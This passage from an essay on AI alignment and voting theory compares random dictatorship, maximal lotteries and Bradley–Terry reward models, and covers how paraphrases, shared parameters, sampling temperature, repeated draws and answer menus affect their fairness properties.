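The bounds above are better for maximal lotteries or the same for both rules, but random dictatorship does better in a simple example. Three people must choose one of themselves as leader or have no leader. Each values their own leadership at 1, anyone else's at 0, and having no leader at 0.1. Everyone ranks having no leader second, so it beats each candidate by two votes to one, and the maximal lottery always selects it. Random dictatorship gives each person a one in three chance of leading, so everyone's expected utility is 0.33 instead of 0.1.

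The rankings have the same form as in the earlier case of three voters and a compromise d, where the compromise looked attractive. If each person valued having no leader above 1/3, it would be better than the draw, but the rankings would be the same. The example is also less convincing with more factions, as the earlier case of a hundred voters showed.

Noisy choices mostly remove the problem. Suppose the three people represent equal groups of voters with η = 4.6. Voters in two of the groups choose no leader over the third group's candidate only 61 percent of the time, because they barely care. Having no leader therefore gets 41 percent of the vote against each candidate. The maximal lottery then never chooses it and chooses each candidate equally often, as random dictatorship would. It wrongly chooses no leader only when voters value that option between about 0.22 and 0.33, and in that range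 a random draw among the candidates is at most 1.5 times as good. The example is a serious objection to maximal lotteries only if voters report even trivial preferences reliably.

A defender of the compromise could object that the average ignores what happens to the losers. After the draw, one person has everything and two have nothing, and the winner might persecute them. This objection is partly about the assumed utilities. If a utility of 0 meant persecution, most people would value having no leader at much more than 0.1, and expected utility would then also favour the compromise.

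The reply is stronger if equality matters in itself. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but *Nash welfare*, the product of people's utilities, is higher for the first answer. In the leadership example, the product after the draw is always zero, compared with 0.001 for the compromise. If we instead multiply expected utilities before the draw, the draw scores higher, with 0.037 compared with 0.001.

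Judging outcomes after the draw makes more sense when a bad answer can injure someone, because a parent who receives dangerous medical advice gains nothing from having had a good chance of better advice. When a user asks for a poem, the worst outcome is one that suits someone else's taste, and there is little reason to give every user a dull poem to avoid that.

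## Paraphrases, prompts, temperature and repeated draws

An election chooses one outcome from a short list of distinct candidates, using ballots cast for that election. A language model can word each answer in many ways, uses the same parameters for every prompt, samples at an adjustable temperature, and may answer the same question millions of times. Each of these differences can cause a policy to lose some of the properties that its voting rule has in theory.

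### Many wordings of one answer

The alternatives are strings of text, so two paraphrases of the same reply count as two alternatives. If every voter ranks them next to each other, they are clones, and this does no harm under random dictatorship or maximal lotteries, which are both clone consistent. For example, adding a paraphrase of G that all eleven voters rank next to G leaves the probabilities of R and B unchanged.

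Adding a second wording of G changes the Bradley–Terry scores. Suppose the labels split evenly between the two wordings. R's Borda count rises from 12 to 19, because R now beats G twice, while the count of the original G rises only from 13 to 18.5. A developer who maximizes the scores therefore gets a model that always answers R instead of G. Under preference matching, G's share of the output instead rises from 41 to 57 percent, counting both wordings, and B's share falls from 22 to 13 percent.

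*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard fit is also unstable when the copies are only approximate. It proposes giving each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. The fit then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers. In the paper's example, the possible answers fill a 1-by-1 square, and the data contain three of its corners, with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy 0.1 away from the third corner reduces that corner's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. The other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. In the eleven-voter example, if the two wordings of G share G's original weight equally, every weighted win rate stays the same and G keeps its lead.

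Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by a small OpenAI model, which also played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions focused on romance scored highest at first, but those focused on art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the weights, the average scores barely changed. They designed the test to show the problem, and they say it doesn't measure how common the problem is in practice.

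The weights depend on how the developer measures distance, usually by comparing numerical representations (embeddings) of the texts. The proof assumes that annotators' opinions change gradually with that distance. This assumption fails if the embedding places opposite answers close together, as if they were near-copies, which could happen with "this drug is safe for infants" and "this drug is unsafe for infants" because they differ by only two letters. The developer must also choose the space of possible answers, and an unusual answer can get a large weight just because the space around it is empty. For example, if three answers lie at 0, 0.2 and 1 on a line, the last has a weight of 0.4 when the space runs from 0 to 1, but 0.7 when it runs from 0 to 2.

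### Near-copies and maximal lotteries

Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change a maximal lottery however close it is to the original. For example, suppose a and a′ are two wordings of one answer, b is a rival, and voters have these rankings:

- 49.5 percent rank them a′, a, b
- 49.5 percent rank them b, a′, a
- 1 percent rank them a, b, a′

Without a′, a beats b with 50.5 percent of the vote, so the maximal lottery always returns a. When the developer adds a′, another wording of a, the result is a cycle: a beats b, b beats a′ with 50.5 percent, and a′ beats a with 99 percent. The maximal lottery now returns b 98 percent of the time. This happens because 1 percent of voters rank b between the two wordings.

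Under random dictatorship, b has a probability of 49.5 percent both before and after the second wording is added. More generally, if a share α of voters rank some other answer between the two wordings, adding the second wording lowers the combined probability of the other answers by at most α. Maximal lotteries are just as safe when the majorities are clear. If a beats every rival with more than 50 percent plus α of the vote, a′ beats them all too, and the lottery returns only the two wordings. Adding a wording is therefore most dangerous on closely divided questions.

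*Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) studies three single-winner rules that handle exact clones correctly. With four or more candidates, all three can fail even if only a few voters rank another candidate between the two near-clones. But in data from Scottish local elections, small deliberating juries and figure-skating competitions, removing one of two similar candidates changed the outcome less often when the pair was closer to being exact clones.

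### One network for every prompt

A voting rule treats each election separately, but a reward model uses the same parameters for all prompts and answers. A linear reward model, which adds up weighted features of the text, can therefore reverse a unanimous preference. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this for the Bradley–Terry loss and most other convex losses in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*.

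An example adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this happens. A single annotator gives two features weights of 0.5 and 1. Answer a has the feature values (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.01, 0.01). The annotator's scores are therefore 0.5 for a, 0 for b and 0.005 for c, so they prefer c to b. The developer then fits two weights whose squares must sum to one. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from the other answers almost entirely in the first feature, so the best fit is about (1, 0.004). This gives c a score of about −0.01 and ranks it below b. Getting b and c in the wrong order barely increases the loss because the two answers are so similar.

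With several annotators, this happens even if the developer doesn't limit the weights. Disagreement among the annotators limits them, because a large difference in scores gives a high loss on any pair where some annotators prefer the lower-scoring answer.

A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity still fails on some datasets when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Two features and three voters are enough for this to happen. Their construction needs more answers as the model becomes more flexible. For polynomials, it uses 8 answers at degree 2 and 112 at degree 10, all in carefully chosen positions. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that large networks often reverse unanimous preferences.

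Better data can also help. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a linear reward model respects unanimity, even on pairs that nobody compared, if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly, the distance between the two answers is the same in every pair, and at least two voters have different preferences. A developer can equalize the distances by rescaling, but covering the directions evenly may require new comparisons. Ge and colleagues instead build the axiom into the method, using a rule that considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model.

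Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the axiom matters even though large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously, because the "voters" can also be a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. With so few voters, all of them will often favour the same answer, and a model that scores the other answer higher has clearly made a mistake.

Prompts can have near-copies too. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that anyone can submit prompts to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, as often as they like. Someone could therefore raise a model's rating by submitting many similar prompts that it answers well. Training that averages over prompts has the same weakness, because repeated prompts have more influence on the shared parameters.

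Applying a rule separately to each prompt can also produce combinations of answers that nobody supports. Suppose 60 percent of voters say that eating meat is wrong and that schools should stop serving it, and the other 40 percent reject both claims. If a model draws a new voter for each question, then 48 percent of the time it accepts one claim and rejects the other. Drawing one voter for the whole conversation avoids this.

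Majority rule has a similar problem. If a third of voters want to build both a library and a pool, a third want only the library and a third want only the pool, a majority supports each project, but a majority also opposes building both.

### Temperature

The software that runs a model usually lets the developer choose a *temperature* T. For a draw among whole answers, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

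π_T(a) = π(a)^(1/T) / Σ π(b)^(1/T), with the sum over all answers b.

At T = 1, this is the trained policy. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the more likely answers, and as T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1. The table shows rounded percentages.

| Trained policy | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship, 60 to 40 split | 60, 40 | 69, 31 | 100, 0 |
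| Random dictatorship, eleven voters (R, G, B) | 45, 36, 18 | 56, 36, 9 | 100, 0, 0 |
| Maximal lottery, eleven voters (R, G, B) | 64, 9, 27 | 83, 2, 15 | 100, 0, 0 |

At T = 0, random dictatorship becomes the *plurality rule*, which picks the alternative with the most first choices. The model is then no longer proportional or strategyproof.

Strategyproofness already fails at T = 0.5. If one of the two voters who rank the colours B, R, G reports R as their first choice, R's probability rises from 56 to 68 percent and B's falls from 9 to 2 percent. For a voter who values B at 1 and G at 0, the lie raises their expected utility when they value R at more than about 0.57.

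A maximal lottery also loses its guarantee when the temperature changes. Among the eleven voters, a model that always answers B beats the T = 0.5 version of the lottery 53 percent of the time.

Other properties don't depend on temperature. An answer with zero probability still has zero probability when the temperature changes, so an ex post efficient policy remains ex post efficient. A policy that always returns the Condorcet winner doesn't change at all. But any axiom that depends on the exact probabilities holds for the deployed model only if the model samples at the temperature the proof assumes.

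Lower temperatures also make paraphrases matter again. Suppose 60 percent of voters support a proposal, but their first choices split evenly between two wordings, while the 40 percent who oppose it all choose the same wording. At T = 1, the model's answer supports the proposal 60 percent of the time. At T = 0.5 this falls to 53 percent, and at T = 0 the answer always opposes the proposal, because the opposing wording has 40 percent and each supporting wording has 30 percent. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) lists plurality among the rules that clones can affect in this way.

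Real systems apply the temperature to each token rather than to the whole answer, so the result also depends on how the answers begin. If all the supporting answers begin with "Yes" and all the opposing ones with "No", a temperature of T = 0.5 raises the probability of "Yes" from 60 to 69 percent. But if the supporting answers begin with three different words, each with a probability of 20 percent, the same temperature reduces their combined share to 43 percent. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before drawing, which has much the same drawbacks as the cutoff on first-choice shares discussed earlier.

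A developer can sometimes correct a policy by changing the temperature. If training without a reference model produces probabilities proportional to exp(2r(a)), and so exaggerates the preferences, drawing whole answers at T = 2 gives exactly the preference-matching policy.

### One draw or many

When many users ask the same question, each answer's share of the output is close to its probability under the policy. If the policy gives the majority's answer with probability 60 percent and the minority's with probability 40 percent, then over a million independent requests the minority's answer will almost certainly make up between 39.8 and 40.2 percent of the output. But a single user who asks three times has a 22 percent chance of not seeing the minority's answer.

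Brandl and colleagues favour lotteries for recurring decisions partly because the results average out, which matters to people who dislike risk. Averaging is much less helpful if each user asks only once. It ensures that the minority's view appears in the output, but not that the people who hold that view receive it. If users are split 60 to 40, as the voters were, a lottery with those odds gives only 52 percent of them the answer they prefer on average, while always giving the majority's answer satisfies 60 percent.

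Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish several ways for a model to reflect diverse views. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives answers in the same proportions as a target population. With exact first-choice shares as the target, this is random dictatorship. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. (The "Overton window" is the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable.)

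A reply that covers several views is one more alternative in the vote, often a compromise that random dictatorship fails to select. An Overton policy requires such a reply regardless of the votes, and someone must decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

Distributional pluralism suits cases where variety across many outputs is useful. For example, Halpern and colleagues suggest that drawing from a mixture of policies could stop a model from repeating the same few ideas in creative work. For one person who wants to understand a dispute, an Overton reply seems much better, since they would learn little about the other side from a reply that presents one side at random.

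### Offering a menu

A model can also offer several separate answers and let the user choose. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, ask how many users this can satisfy. The model draws k answers, a rival offers one, and the model succeeds if the user likes at least one of its answers as much as the rival's. The best success rate that any method can guarantee for every population is

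k / (k + 1),

which is one half for one answer, three quarters for three and nine tenths for nine.

No method can do better in general, because users may rank the answers in every possible order equally often. If the rival's answer isn't on the menu, each of the k + 1 answers is then equally likely to be a given user's favourite, so the rival wins with probability 1/(k + 1). With a huge number of possible answers, the rival can nearly always find one that isn't on the menu.

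To reach this rate, Cai and Zheng use a game with k + 1 players. Each player draws one answer and wins if a random user strictly prefers it to all the others. In a symmetric equilibrium, every player uses the same policy and at most one can win, so each wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1). No rival answer can beat k draws from the equilibrium policy with a higher probability, so the k draws satisfy at least k/(k + 1) of users against any rival answer.

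Nash learning doesn't benefit in the same way. If 51 percent of users prefer a to b, its equilibrium always returns a. A menu of a hundred draws then contains a hundred copies of a, and a rival who offers b still attracts 49 percent of users.

The table shows success rates against the best rival when 60 percent of users prefer a to b and there are no other answers.

| Answers drawn | Guarantee for any population | Nash learning | Random dictatorship | Cai and Zheng's game |
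|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 67% | 60% | 86% | 88% |
| 3 | 75% | 60% | 91% | 94% |

The last column follows from the equilibrium condition. A player who draws a wins only if the user prefers a and the k other players all draw b, which has probability 0.6 · π(b)^k. A player who draws b wins with probability 0.4 · π(a)^k. Setting these equal gives

π(a)/π(b) = (0.6/0.4)^(1/k).

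With two answers, the equilibrium is the random dictatorship lottery at temperature k. As the menu grows, the best policy moves towards an even split, because the popular answer will almost certainly appear anyway and extra draws are more useful if they produce the other one.

Cai and Zheng say the game with k = 1 is the same as Nash learning, which is true only if identical answers count as half a win. Under their convention for rankings, a player who draws the same answer as the opponent gets nothing, so in the one-answer equilibrium here each player draws a 60% of the time rather than always.

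Random dictatorship does well in this table, but it can fail badly when there are more answers. In the earlier example of a hundred voters who all rank d second, three draws include a given user's favourite only 3 percent of the time. A rival who offers d wins over the users whose favourites were not drawn. The equilibrium of the four-player game still satisfies at least 75 percent.

These results make a strong case against collapsing to one answer when users can choose from a menu. But such a policy may be difficult to train, and self-play has not been proven to reach the equilibrium in general when k is above 1. A developer can approximate the equilibrium by storing all the policies from training, picking one at random for each request and drawing all k answers from it. However, reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds. The guarantee also assumes that users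 read every answer and choose well, or that a helper model correctly predicts their choice.

### Questions with a right answer

The case for proportional output applies only to what Ge and colleagues call legitimate differences of opinion, not to mistakes about matters of fact. If 40 percent of annotators choose the wrong dose of a medicine, a model that recommends that dose to 40 percent of users doesn't represent anyone fairly.

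When annotators' errors are independent, majority rule is much more accurate than random dictatorship. If each of 101 annotators has a 60 percent chance of choosing the correct answer out of two, random dictatorship is right 60 percent of the time and the majority about 98 percent. The maximal lottery and Nash learning both follow the majority here, as does random dictatorship at T = 0.

Majority rule fails when most annotators share the same misconception. If 60 percent believe a myth, the maximal lottery always selects it, and random dictatorship selects it 60 percent of the time. Collecting more votes won't help. Showing the user both answers won't help either, because a user who could identify the true one would probably not need to ask. The developer needs evidence from outside the vote, such as a calculation or a reliable source, and should exclude false answers before applying any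 voting rule.

Uncertainty about a fact doesn't justify random answers. If there is a 30 percent chance of rain, a model should tell every user so, instead of telling 30 percent of them that it will rain and the rest that it won't.

Many questions combine facts with values. Deciding whether to raise the minimum wage, for example, involves the empirical question of whether an increase would reduce employment and a value judgment about how much job loss would be acceptable in return for higher pay. A developer could require every admissible answer to describe the evidence accurately, including its uncertainty, and use the voting rule only to choose among answers that differ in their recommendations.
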